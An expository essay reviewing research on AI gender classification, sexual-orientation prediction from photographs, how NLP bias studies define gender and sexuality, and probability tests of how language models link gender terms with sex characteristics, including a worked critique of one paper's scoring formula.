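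Someone who defines women by biology, as Byrne and Stock do, will reject the premise about self-knowledge, but part of Keyes's case doesn't depend on it. Several papers proposed using the software to control access to toilets, alerting an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender walked in. Keyes points out that police already get called on trans people in toilets, and that the alert would automate this. At 2017 error rates, it would also have gone off for at least one in five darker-skinned women, most of whom presumably weren't trans.

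*Discursive Harms*, Keyes's essay in the magazine *Real Life* about software that sorts medical records by sex, argues that a system's labels also limit later research. Researchers cannot use a program with only two sex labels to find out whether medical implants fail more often in intersex patients.

### Photographs of trans and non-binary people

Keyes had called for an audit using photographs of trans people, and Scheuerman and his colleagues carried one out. They first examined ten commercial services. Eight classified gender, all with two classes. The researchers then collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags, and ran them through the gender classifiers of four companies. They counted "male" as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman. These are the percentages that each system got wrong:

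| | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.6 | 4.6 | 9.4 | 38.3 |
| Clarifai | 4.9 | 1.7 | 22.6 | 24.0 |
| IBM | 1.4 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 28.6 |
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 0.6 | 12.9 | 27.1 |

The study's reported accuracy for the other three hashtags, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender, is 0%. This figure was deduced rather than measured, because none of the systems had a label that could have been correct.

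Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the companies' training data contained few trans people and a narrow range of men, but they couldn't inspect the data. The error rate for all trans men could well be lower than in this sample, because people who tag a photograph #transman have chosen to be visible as trans, and some may be early in their transition. Some of the men under #man may also be trans. Still, the gap between the 2% and 30% error rates is too large for a few ambiguous hashtags to explain. The researchers destroyed the photographs to protect the people in them, so nobody can rerun the test on the same pictures.

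The captions give some idea of how an error might affect the person. One trans woman complained that someone in a shop had called her "sir" after she had spent an hour getting ready, and three of the four classifiers labelled her male. A genderqueer user had written in capitals that nobody should call them a girl, and all four classifiers labelled them female. The researchers accept that a correct label could also please someone, such as a trans woman having a bad day. They didn't ask the Instagram users how they would feel about being labelled correctly or incorrectly.

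### What counts as an error

Suppose strangers usually take a certain trans man for a woman, and a classifier labels him female. Gender Shades, which used annotators' judgments from names and appearance, might well count that label as correct, while the Instagram study would count it as an error. Both audits report "accuracy", but they measure it against different reference labels.

In 2021 Roxanne Tickle, an Australian trans woman, sent a selfie to Giggle, an app for women only. The app's software classified her as female and let her in. Months later the founder looked at the photograph, decided that Tickle was a man and removed her. An Australian federal court ruled in 2024 that this was indirect discrimination, and the company appealed. Tickle would say the software was right and the founder would say it was wrong. Testing it on more selfies wouldn't resolve this, because they disagree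 about whether she is a woman.

The right labels to audit against depend on the system's purpose, as with any gender record. The Berlin ticket machines were meant to give women a discount, so self-description seems the better standard, and asking customers their gender would have been easier than photographing them.

An audit can therefore give a reason not to use a classifier for some job. For example, a 38% error rate for trans men would be a reason not to let the classifier control a door. But an audit can't show that access should depend on gender at all, so Keyes's objection to such a door would be just as strong if the error rate fell to zero.

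### Replacing the labels

Adding a "non-binary" label is unlikely to fix the 0% accuracy for non-binary people, because the network would need to learn what they look like, and they don't share a look. Scheuerman and colleagues also worry that hostile governments could use software that recognises trans people. They would prefer companies to consider labelling visible features instead of gender. A make-up advertiser, for example, wants to reach people who wear make-up, some of whom are men. University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019) gives "long hair" as another possible label. It also reports that two systems gave different genders for Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, who is a man.

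This proposal works only if the companies' customers cooperate. Dong and Wang (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* that anyone who treats long hair as a stand-in for femininity has rebuilt a gender classifier in a cruder form.

### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

A system that reads sexual orientation from faces can be dangerous because it is accurate. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University published a study of about 35,000 photographs from an American dating site. They ran the photographs through an existing face-recognition network and trained a simple model on its output. Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the model identified the gay man 81% of the time. For women, it was right 71% of the time. With five photographs per person, its accuracy rose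 to 91% for men and 83% for women. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women, compared with 50% for guessing.

The 91% doesn't mean the model is right about 91% of men. In *Author Note*, their reply to critics, Kosinski and Wang (2022) imagine 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 would be gay and 53 straight. A government that arrested all 100 for being gay would be wrong about most of them and would miss 23 gay men. Among the ten men with the highest scores, however, nine would be gay.

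Kosinski and Wang present their study as a warning about privacy, and they acknowledge that everyone in it was white, American and openly gay or straight. Critics objected that people choose dating photographs to attract a particular sex. Kosinski and Wang reply that the model did about as well on Facebook pictures, and that human judges guessed sexuality from the dating photographs no more accurately than judges in earlier studies had from standardised laboratory photographs. The second reply is weak, because a model may use cues that people overlook.

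The main dispute is over what the model detected. Kosinski and Wang report that the faces it rated most likely to belong to gay men had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads. They connect this with the theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape, though they deny having proved it. They also report differences that are not innate, such as lesbians wearing less eye make-up than straight women, and straight men and lesbians wearing baseball caps more often.

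Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell argued in 2018 that such choices could explain most of the result. They surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. Given a lesbian and a straight woman, someone who guesses that the one wearing eyeshadow is straight, and tosses a coin when both or neither wear it, would be right 63% of the time. Adding six yes-or-no questions, on topics such as lipstick and hair length, raises this to 70%. The model was right 71% of the time when it had one photograph of each woman.

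Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) used 20,910 new photographs from dating sites and again predicted sexual orientation, with an accuracy of 68% for men and 77% for women. Accuracy was still 63% and 72% when the faces were heavily blurred. Such blurring removes most of the jaw's shape, so colour and brightness must carry much of the information. But the models' predictions stayed stable when the same person changed make-up, glasses or facial hair, which counts against a simple version of the grooming explanation. Leuner left open what the predictions depend on. The title of a second replication, by Dawei Wang in 2022, attributes the result to "presentation in self-posted facial images".

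Queer in AI, a volunteer organisation, places software of this kind in the tradition of physiognomy, the old belief that faces reveal character. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Queer In AI*, describe the software's inferences about gender and sexuality as false. That description is fair if the software is said to detect an inborn nature, since nobody has shown that faces reveal one. But the replications make it hard to deny that the photographs contain information about sexual orientation, which a hostile government could use whether it came from hormones or makeup.

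### What Butler's theory predicts

The main result of Gender Shades can be explained without a theory of gender. A network trained on few darker-skinned women will probably misclassify them often, whatever makes someone a woman. The 0% accuracy for non-binary people also needs no such theory, because a classifier with only the labels "male" and "female" can't classify them correctly.

Butler would expect these errors on trans people from software that learned from people who follow gender norms. Byrne and Stock would expect them too, because a network that has learned bodily signs of sex will sometimes classify a trans man by those signs, so the errors don't favor Butler's theory over their view. IBM's system classified one photograph of a man in drag as female and Microsoft's classified it as male, so both dress and anatomy may play a part. A researcher could learn more by photographing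 the same people with and without wigs and make-up.

The eyeshadow result comes closest to something Butler's theory would predict. Butler's heterosexual matrix ties looking feminine to desiring men, so women who depart from one part of that norm might more often depart from the other. Signs such as eyeshadow should also vary with place and period, so a model trained on American dating profiles should do much worse on photographs from Seoul, or from 1950, than it would if it relied on the effects of hormones on bone. However, a sociologist who thinks lesbians simply pick up one another's style would predict the same, without holding that acts produce gender.

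Butler's and Keyes's accounts of gender give different reasons to object to these systems. Keyes holds that each person has a gender that only that person can know. Butler's 1988 essay argues that no inner gender exists before its performance, so a camera has none to detect. Scheuerman and colleagues draw on both ideas, citing Butler on performance and describing gender as "subjective and internally held". Either view implies that a face can't reveal an inner gender, but only Keyes's makes people's self-descriptions the correct labels for testing a system.

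Butler would add that a machine that prints someone a women's ticket is repeating the midwife's announcement that a newborn is a girl. The claim that such repetition changes how people dress or see themselves would distinguish Butler's theory from its rivals, but none of these studies tested it.

### Withdrawals, the EU ban and practice in late 2026

Companies have since changed or withdrawn several of the audited products. In February 2020 Google replaced labels such as "man" and "woman" in its image-labelling service with "person", saying that software can't infer gender from appearance. IBM gave up general-purpose face analysis that June, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling. In June 2022 Microsoft closed its gender classifier to new customers and gave existing ones a year to stop using it, with an exception for tools that help blind people. It also withdrew its labels for hair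 and make-up, although Scheuerman's team had recommended labels of this kind instead of gender.

Amazon kept its two gender classes. It tells developers in its documentation that the labels describe how a face looks, not the person's gender identity, and advises against using them for decisions about someone's rights or access to services.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as the measurements of a face, to infer an individual's sexual orientation. The ban also covers race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sex life, but not gender. A shop in Paris may therefore still use cameras to count men and women, though the Act requires it to inform the people concerned. The ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets, which allows some auditing.

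Predicting gender remains common in research. Dong and Wang observe that the same research communities condemn the practice and rely on it, often to estimate disparities where no labels exist. One use is to check whether image generators show women less often than men in certain jobs. The people in those pictures don't exist, so an auditor can't ask their gender and has to infer it from how they look.

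## Reviews of how bias research defines gender and sexuality

Keyes found that 94.8% of papers on automatic gender recognition treated gender as binary. Other reviewers have since made similar counts for natural language processing (NLP), which includes chatbots, translation and hate-speech detection. In each review, coders read the papers and count how many fit each of a set of descriptions.

### Gender in 176 papers

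Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, coded 176 papers on gender bias. Some later work gives the total as 200, perhaps because their abstract says "nearly 200". They took 126 papers from the bibliographies of earlier surveys in the summer of 2020. In September 2021 they searched three databases for newer work, found 85 suitable papers and picked 50 of them at random. A paper could receive several codes, including these:

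| Code | What it means | First round (126) | Second round (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | considers only men and women | 118 | 41 |
| Underspecified | never clearly says what gender is, but the method gives an idea | 62 | 24 |
| Undefined | neither the text nor the method shows what gender is | 7 | 2 |
| Essentialist | claims a fundamental difference between men and women | 12 | 1 |
| Trans-inclusive | covers more than cisgender men and women, in theory and method | 1 | 7 |
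| Nonbinary-inclusive | covers more than two genders, in theory and method | 1 | 4 |

(Cisgender people are those whose gender identity matches the sex recorded at their birth.)

Of the 176 papers, 159 (90%) considered only men and women. The first round had 118 of these binary papers, including all 62 underspecified ones. A paper that compares only "he" with "she" uses two genders even if it never defines gender. The coders could not classify another seven papers in that round because they gave too little information. The one remaining paper, apparently Cao and Daumé's study of pronouns, is praised by Devinney and colleagues for including trans people in both its theory and its method.

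Most of the papers used a proxy for gender. Over the two rounds, 52 used pronouns, 46 used word lists, 35 used pairs such as "king" and "queen", and 29 used first names. One popular set of word lists, supposedly of words that are gendered by definition, includes "uterus", "testosterone" and "ovarian cancer". Several papers called the sentence "He gave birth" meaningless or biologically inaccurate. Devinney and colleagues, who take Butler's theory as their guide, reply that trans men do give birth. Their point doesn't depend on Butler's theory, since the sentence is sometimes true, though rarely.

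About a fifth of the papers in the first round, and a third in the second, acknowledged that gender isn't binary but used a binary method. One recommended that future work consider non-binary genders, yet defined gender bias as a preference for "one gender over the other".

### Sexuality in 55 papers

Hobbs adapted this approach to papers that measure bias about sexuality. Searches of two computing databases in early 2025 produced 65 candidates, of which 55 remained after closer reading. The main codes were these:

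- Underspecified (38 papers): the paper doesn't clearly define sexuality, though a reader can infer a definition from the data or method. Three more papers were undefined, and only 14 gave some kind of definition.
- Identity word list (40 papers): a fixed list of words such as "gay", "straight" and "asexual" represents sexuality, for example in the slot of a template.
- No intersectional analysis (48 papers): the paper measures bias about sexuality separately from bias about race, gender and so on. It might have one result for lesbians and another for Black people but none for Black lesbians, who may face a kind of prejudice that neither result captures. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" for this problem in 1989.

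Some of the word lists were fairly long, and 27 papers covered more than three sexual identities. Six papers acknowledged that sexuality is a spectrum or hard to quantify, but all six still used identity words to detect bias. Ten papers covered only homosexuality and, in some cases, heterosexuality. Hobbs gives their share as 23.6%, but 10 out of 55 is 18.2%. Adding the three papers that also covered bisexuality would bring the total to 13, which is 23.6%.

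### Terms in the wrong category

Hobbs found several papers that mixed up gender and sexuality. By Hobbs's account, Navigli and colleagues (2023) gave "non-binary" as an example of a sexual orientation, although they discussed gender bias elsewhere in the paper. Elsafoury (2023) put "transgender" in a table row for sexual orientation, two lines below a row for gender. Hassan and colleagues (2021) made the opposite mistake by listing "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "asexual" under gender identity.

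Hobbs suggests that researchers try to limit gender to two values, so they move any other term to a different category. This explanation is plausible for "non-binary" and "transgender", but it doesn't explain why anyone would classify "lesbian" as a gender identity.

Misclassifying a gender identity as a sexual orientation can change a result. Suppose that software for detecting abuse wrongly flags 10% of harmless sentences containing "gay", 10% of those containing "lesbian" and 40% of those containing "non-binary". If a tester files all three words under sexual orientation, the average error rate for that category is 20%, twice the rate for the two words that belong there. The gender category, with only "man" and "woman" in it, might show no problem.

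The word "queer" poses a different problem because it can refer to gender, sexuality or both. Costa-jussà and colleagues (2023) excluded it from an analysis for this reason. That keeps the categories separate, but the analysis doesn't show how models treat a word that many people use for themselves. The team could have reported results for "queer" separately. Hobbs accepts that a single "LGBTQ" category can support valid conclusions. Results for that category would at least include "queer", but they wouldn't show which people a model treats worst.

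CrowS-Pairs, a well-known benchmark of paired sentences, contains a pair in which "lesbians" in one sentence becomes "white" in the other. If a model finds one sentence more probable, nobody can tell whether the difference is due to sexuality or race.

Researchers also tend to study gender bias and LGBTQ bias in separate papers. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) observes that work on "gender bias" mostly compares cisgender men and women, while work on trans people is labeled LGBTQ bias.

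### Papers about queer people

Weber, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Queer NLP*, reviewed 86 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of NLP research. Their ten search terms returned 3,864 entries, including many duplicates and some papers by people named Gay. They filtered these by hand to 55 papers, then added 19 from a 2025 conference and others that they knew of or found through other search engines.

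Weber and colleagues excluded papers that merely list sexuality among other demographic categories, so their sample consists of papers by researchers who had given queer people some thought. Hobbs's sample also includes general bias tests that happen to have a few relevant words. Even so, Weber and colleagues report that every paper specifically about queerness relied on lists of identities. Twenty-five papers were about pronouns, 13 about stereotypes and under-representation, and 12 about the misreading of identity words as insults or negative language. English featured in 66 of the 86 papers.

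The review also criticises binary views of gender, but it doesn't count the papers that use them, so it can't show whether practice has improved since Devinney's review. Its argument that the acceptability of words changes over time is more useful for anyone building a benchmark, because a list of acceptable words can go out of date. "Transvestite", for example, was once a neutral clinical term and is now derogatory. Weber and colleagues want queer people to keep revising such lists, and to be able to refuse classification altogether.

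### Why researchers keep to two genders

Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on AI bias published since 2014. Of the 151 that dealt with gender, 138 (91%) used only two genders. Of those 138, 114 (83%) called this a limitation, a much larger share than the fifth to a third that Devinney and colleagues found. Major NLP conferences began to require a limitations section around 2022, which probably explains some of the difference. The two teams may also have differed in what they counted as an acknowledgement.

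The reason researchers usually give for using only two categories is a lack of data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), for example, compares stories written by language models with American employment statistics, which count only men and women in each job. Some methods also need exactly two groups. Hobbs quotes a paper that compares "straight" with "gay" because its technique works on pairs.

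Language can be an obstacle too. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that German makes it harder to refer to non-binary people. Two of the papers in Devinney's review tried to include the English singular "they", but the models tended to treat it as a plural, so the researchers couldn't compare the results directly with those for "he" and "she".

Researchers can sometimes make up for a lack of data. In an earlier study of news articles, Devinney and colleagues set up a category for people who were neither men nor women. It filled with mixed groups of men and women because the articles hardly mentioned non-binary people, so they collected other texts that mentioned them.

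Another paper in their review used two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets" and added that this was not a rejection of non-binary gender. Devinney and colleagues still call it a clear rejection. That seems too harsh, because a researcher can use data while thinking them incomplete. Their better point is that if every new dataset copies the categories of older ones so that people can compare results, data on non-binary gender will remain missing.

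### How reliable the counts are

The simplest code, whether a paper uses only two genders, is probably the most reliable. Devinney's team found that 90% of papers did, and Ghosh and Wilson found 91%, though the samples may overlap. The "essentialist" code depends much more on the coder. The reviewers define it as a specific claim of fundamental difference, but they also apply it to papers that conflate bodies with gender presentation, whatever the authors intended. A coder who followed the stricter definition might have found fewer than 12 essentialist papers in the first round. A coder who shared Byrne's view of sex might not have thought the label described a fault.

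Hobbs is the sole author of the sexuality review, which was also a bachelor's thesis, so the 55 papers probably reflect one person's judgement. Weber and colleagues had a single person read each paper too, but a second person coded 11 papers chosen at random, and the two agreed about 90% of the time. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

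κ was 0.62 for whether a paper addressed intersectionality. Two coders would get this value if they agreed on ten of the 11 papers, with one coder marking one paper as intersectional and the other marking two. Chance agreement would then be 76%, and (0.91 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) is about 0.62. If they had also agreed on the remaining paper, κ would have been 1. A check on 11 papers is therefore very imprecise, and this one didn't cover how the papers defined gender or sexuality.

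The reviews also aren't independent of one another. Hobbs borrowed most of the method from Hannah Devinney's team, and both Devinney and Hobbs co-wrote Weber's review. All the reviews rely heavily on the ACL Anthology, where English dominates. Weber and colleagues point to workshops in Spain, Italy and Brazil that cover subjects missing from the English research, such as recognising reclaimed slurs in Italian.

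### Whether a missing definition makes a result wrong

None of these reviewers repeated a study with a better definition to see whether its result changed. Their counts show how often papers leave something out, not how often the papers are wrong. A finding that a model prefers "he" to "she" for engineers is still valid even if the paper never explains what gender is, as long as nobody extends it to people who go by "they".

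A paper can also define gender in a sophisticated way and then not use the definition. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (Urchs, Thurner and colleagues, 2025) describes gender as fluid, non-binary and created through social interaction, and cites Devinney's review. It then compares how visible male and female professors in Germany are online. A student assigned each of 1,382 professors a gender from the name and photograph on a university web page. The student was told to write "unknown" unless absolutely certain, but never did. Urchs and colleagues concede that assigning gender this way isn't best practice, but say it wasn't feasible to contact everyone.

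The student was recording perceived gender, and could be certain that a non-binary professor was a man or a woman. This may not matter much for this study, because a few such cases would hardly affect an average over more than a thousand people. Perceived gender could even be the right variable if, for example, journalists write less about professors they take to be women.

The choice of professors matters more. Men had more Google results than women in most categories, but Urchs and colleagues counted two fields together. 77% of the women worked in social work or social pedagogy, compared with half of the men, and the rest of both groups were computer scientists. If computer scientists appear online more often, this difference alone could put men ahead, as with the departments at Berkeley. Comparing men and women within each field would correct this, but a better theory of gender wouldn't.

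Some definitions distort results. Hobbs found at least three papers that used HurtLex, a dictionary of offensive words that treats homosexuality as an element of hate speech. A test based on HurtLex may count "my brother is gay" as hurtful, so a model that mentions gay people in a friendly way could get a worse score than one that never mentions them.

The word lists with medical terms carry a similar risk. Many of the papers in Devinney's review tested word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. If "ovarian cancer" is on the female list, "nurse" may score as female partly because both appear in medical writing. Medical terms on the male list may offset this, but the researcher would have to check.

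*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) uses "gender" to mean the category that a model attributes to an imagined writer from stereotypical cues. The study gave models phrases in the style of a young child and recorded whether they took the writer for a girl, a boy or a non-binary child. Butler and Byrne could both accept this short definition for the purposes of the test, because it does not commit them to a view of what gender is.

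## Probability tests of how language models link gender and sex

Devinney's team objected to word lists that count "uterus" and "ovarian cancer" as female words. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), one of the best-known papers on gender bias, removed job stereotypes from word embeddings but treated the link between "she" and ovarian cancer as appropriate. A later group of researchers saw that decision as a sign of what bias tests were missing and used Butler's theory to design a different test.

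### Removing stereotypes from word embeddings

Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly studied an embedding trained on Google News articles that represents each word by 300 numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "woman" from those for "man" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". A program can use this to solve the puzzle "man is to king as woman is to what?" With "computer programmer" in place of "king", the answer was "homemaker". A search engine that used the embedding might rank John's web page above Mary's in a search for a computer science student, even if the two students' pages differed only in their names.

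To correct the embedding, the researchers took ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", and calculated the main direction in which the pairs differ, which they called the gender direction. For each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they removed the part that lies along this direction and rescaled the rest. In a toy embedding with two numbers per word, where the first stands for gender, "nurse" might be (0.6, 0.8). Removing the gender part leaves (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1). The last step puts "he" and "she" at equal distances from every neutral word.

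Bolukbasi and colleagues had to decide which words were neutral. They exempted words they considered gendered by definition, such as "father", and described "uterus" as arguably gender-specific. They also had American crowd workers rate 150 analogies that the embedding had produced from "she" and "he", with ten workers per analogy. At least five of the ten rated the analogy as appropriate in 72 cases and as stereotyped in 29. The stereotyped analogies included "she is to sewing as he is to carpentry", and the appropriate ones included "she is to ovarian cancer as he is to prostate cancer".

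Unlike "father", which means a male parent, "ovarian cancer" is defined by an organ and not a gender. The term is linked with "she" because most people with ovaries are women, but there are exceptions, such as trans men who have ovaries.

### Three requirements drawn from Butler

Franziska Sofia Hafner, Ana Valdivia and Luc Rocher of the University of Oxford criticise the decision about ovarian cancer in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*. They think it builds in what Keyes had called the folk understanding of gender: there are two genders, nobody's gender changes, and the body determines it. From Butler's argument that language helps to produce gender, they derive three requirements for a language model:

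- it should not equate gender with biological sex;
- it should have a meaningful representation of every gender term, including words such as "nonbinary" and "genderqueer";
- it should not link any gender term with harmful stereotypes.

*Gender Trouble in Word Embeddings*, a 2024 audit of Google's language model BERT, had used another requirement, that a model adapt as social norms change. It concluded that a single version of BERT can't do this, though further training might help. It also found that BERT represents gender and sex as binary, with narrower representations for words associated with maleness. The Oxford team's three requirements don't include adapting to new norms, although this is arguably the idea closest to Butler's view that a norm lasts only as long as people keep repeating it.

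The requirement to separate gender from sex fits Butler's theory less well, because Butler criticised that distinction. Hafner and colleagues quote Butler's suggestion that sex may be as culturally constructed as gender, yet their test lists testosterone as a male characteristic and estrogen as a female one. Any test of this link probably needs such lists. Someone could endorse all three requirements while accepting the ordinary distinction between sex and gender and rejecting the rest of Butler's theory.

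### "The person who has testosterone is"

The team tested 16 models that anyone can download, ranging from a Google T5 model with 60.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a Meta Llama model with 70.6 billion. The researchers gave each model the opening "The person who has testosterone is" and recorded the probability of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", a term that some Indigenous North Americans use. They did the same for nine other characteristics, dividing the full set of ten into two lists. The male list was "male", penis, prostate, testosterone and XY chromosomes, and the female list was "female", vagina, uterus, estrogen and XX chromosomes.

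Many of the probabilities are tiny, so the researchers compare their logarithms. A log probability ratio is

log P(A) − log P(B)

The log ratio of the probabilities of A and B is zero when they are equally probable and positive when A is more probable. With natural logarithms, a value of 1.39 means A is four times as probable as B.

One of their measures compares the same ending after a female and a male characteristic, for example

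log P(a man | The person who has estrogen is) − log P(a man | The person who has testosterone is)

If these probabilities were 0.001 and 0.004, the result would be −1.39. A negative number means the male characteristic makes the ending more likely.

The results were mostly negative for "a man" and mostly positive for "a woman", with fewer exceptions in the larger models. The other five endings, which included "transgender" and "nonbinary", tended slightly towards the female characteristics in the smaller models and showed no consistent pattern in the larger ones. No model ranked any of them first. The two largest models, Llama and Mixtral, ranked the conventional ending first for all ten characteristics.

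### Working the main index by hand

To compare whole models, the team combines the log probabilities for all ten characteristics and seven endings into one score, the "Folk–Subversive" log probability ratio:

score = (1/|G|) × Σ_g Σ_s δ(g, s) × log P(g | s)

Here g is an ending, s is a characteristic and |G| is the number of endings. The sign δ is +1 for pairings that match the folk understanding ("a man" after a male characteristic and "a woman" after a female one) and −1 for every other pairing. A score above zero is meant to show that the model favours the folk pairings.

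All 16 published scores are positive, ranging from 0.42 for the smallest T5 model to 3.22 for Mixtral, which has 46.7 billion parameters. Larger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between size and score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order by size as by score.

However, the formula as printed can't have produced these numbers. Take a model with no preferences, which gives every ending a log probability of −10 after every characteristic:

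| Pairings | Number | Sign | Log probability of each | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk | 10 | + | −10 | −100 |
| All others | 60 | − | −10 | +600 |

The total is +500, or about +71 when divided by the seven endings, but a neutral model should score zero. The score subtracts six times as many log probabilities as it adds, and log probabilities are negative, so a model scores higher simply by assigning every ending a lower probability. If every cell were −20, the score would be 143.

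The paper's charts show some endings with probabilities around 10⁻¹⁸ (a log probability of about −41), so the printed formula would give the real models scores far above 3.22. The team must have calculated the scores in some other way, but the version published at the FAccT conference has the same formula, with no other normalisation described and no link to the team's code. The score chart's caption also gives the number of gender terms as six instead of seven, which would change the neutral model's figure from 71 to 67.

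Subtracting the average log probability of the other 60 pairings from the average of the ten folk pairings fixes the neutral model's score, which becomes zero, but it can give a high score to a model that ignores the sex characteristics completely. Suppose such a model always gives "a man" and "a woman" a log probability of −10 and the five rarer endings −30. The folk pairings average −10. The other 60 consist of ten at −10 and 50 at −30, so they average −26.7 and the model scores 16.7. This model doesn't link testosterone with men at all, and it scores high only because words like "genderqueer" are rare.

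Comparing one ending after two characteristics avoids this problem, because the rarity of the ending cancels out. These comparisons do support the finding that models link "a man" with male characteristics and "a woman" with female ones. Their average would also be zero for the model that ignores sex characteristics. The published scores could plausibly be such averages, though the paper doesn't describe one. If so, the conventional pairing was typically about 1.5 times as probable as its counterpart in the smallest T5 model and 25 times as probable in Mixtral.

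I would therefore put less weight on the 0.89 than on the simpler observation that the conventional pattern has fewer exceptions in larger models.

Size may also not be the cause of the rise, because the largest models are also the newest and were trained on different text. Within each of the five model families, the largest model scored higher than the smallest, which is better evidence for an effect of size. But larger models pick up most patterns in text more accurately, including harmless ones such as the link between kings and crowns. The team didn't measure a harmless link for comparison, so the rise could be part of a general improvement in prediction. The *Proceedings of the 6th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* include a similar result for stereotypes. On a Japanese question-answering benchmark, models with more parameters were more accurate but had higher bias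 scores.

### Rare words and random nouns

To test whether the models had meaningful representations of the rarer gender terms, the team generated 50 random nouns of 9 to 13 letters and removed three that refer to people, such as "bartender". They used the median probability of the remaining 47, which include "courthouse" and "pepperoni", as a baseline. If a model gives "genderqueer" a probability below this baseline, it may not have learned that the word describes a person.

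In the largest T5 model, all five of the rarer gender terms scored below the baseline of random nouns, which produce ungrammatical sentences such as "The person who has testosterone is courthouse". In Mixtral, "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" did too. These results are weaker evidence against the models than they appear, because the random nouns match the gender terms only roughly in length and not in how common they are. "Apartment", one of the random nouns, appears in ordinary text far more often than "genderqueer". A fairer baseline would use equally rare words for people.

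Many models also split rare words into several tokens. If a model splits "nonbinary" into three, the probability of the word is

P(non) × P(bi | non) × P(nary | nonbi)

Multiplying probabilities of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.00009. The team adds the logarithms, which is equivalent. For a model that writes from left to right, the result is the correct probability of that exact spelling, but it leaves out the model's probability for "non-binary" with a hyphen. RoBERTa, an older model from Facebook, fills in blanks instead, and the product of its probabilities for several neighbouring blanks may not equal the probability of the whole word.

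A model can also represent a word well and still give it a low probability in a particular sentence. *Gender Identity in Pretrained Language Models* (Knuples, Falenska and Miletić, 2024) examined models' internal representations and found information about every gender identity it covered, though to different extents. The differences were largest for cisgender women and non-binary people. So the low probabilities show that the models rarely produce these words in these contexts, but not that the models lack information about what the words mean.

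The test also relies on a single sentence frame. Hafner and colleagues argue that even small differences in probability are meaningful because a model gives the same numbers every time, but rewording the sentence might change the result. For example, "My patient has a prostate and identifies as" could easily change how the endings rank, since it makes clear that the question is about identity.

### Mental and physical illness

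For the stereotype requirement, the team used openings such as "The person who is transgender has" and recorded the probabilities of 110 illness terms, 40 mental and 70 physical. They compared each one with its probability after "The person who is a man has":

log P(depression | transgender) − log P(depression | a man)

If "depression" were four times as probable after "transgender", its log ratio would be 1.39. If "pneumonia" were half as probable, its log ratio would be −0.69. The team then checked whether the mental illnesses tended to have higher log ratios than the physical ones.

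Mental illnesses often had higher probability ratios for the trans and non-binary terms. In the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, the probability of "post-traumatic stress" rose more than that of any other illness when "transgender" replaced "a man". "Body dysmorphia" appeared eight times among the three illnesses with the largest increases. For "a woman", mental illnesses had higher ratios in GPT-2 and RoBERTa but not in T5, Llama or Mixtral.

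The paper calls the pattern for trans and non-binary terms consistent, but its significance tests are more mixed. Among the largest models of the five families, the difference between mental and physical illnesses was significant in 22 of 30 comparisons. The 30 include those for "a woman". The difference was significant in only two of the six comparisons for the largest Llama model, and in none for the smaller RoBERTa model.

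The kinds of text in which these words appear could explain part of the difference. "Nonbinary" occurs mostly in recent writing about identity, which often discusses mental health, while "a man" occurs in every kind of text, including reports on malaria. Mixtral assigned parasitic worm infections a lower probability after the trans and non-binary terms, and the researchers consider such links spurious. The results for body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, may arise partly because its name resembles that of gender dysphoria, the distress some trans people feel about a mismatch between their body and their gender. Surveys also find higher rates of depression and anxiety among trans people. Hafner and colleagues did not compare their results with medical knowledge, so their study can't show how far the models exaggerate real differences.

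Ten of the 16 models belong to the GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 families, whose training text ends between 2017 and about 2019. The Llama and Mistral models are newer, but they are base models, which lack the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The results are therefore better evidence of what models learn from text than of what a chatbot in late 2026 would tell a patient. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026) examines conversations rather than single sentences.

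### Whether an accurate association can be a bias

Many doctors would say that the models are right about testosterone, since adult men typically have more than ten times as much of it in their blood as women. If about 99.5% of people with a prostate call themselves men, which is in line with the census of England and Wales, a model that matched this figure would make "a man" 199 times as probable as all the other gender endings combined, a log ratio of 5.3. A model with a log ratio of zero would treat "a man" and the other endings combined as equally probable, which would be wrong about the population.

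The association can also be useful in medicine. When a woman reports sudden abdominal pain, a doctor should consider pregnancy and problems with the ovaries, even if she mentions neither. An AI medical assistant that did not associate women with ovaries would serve most women worse and could miss an emergency.

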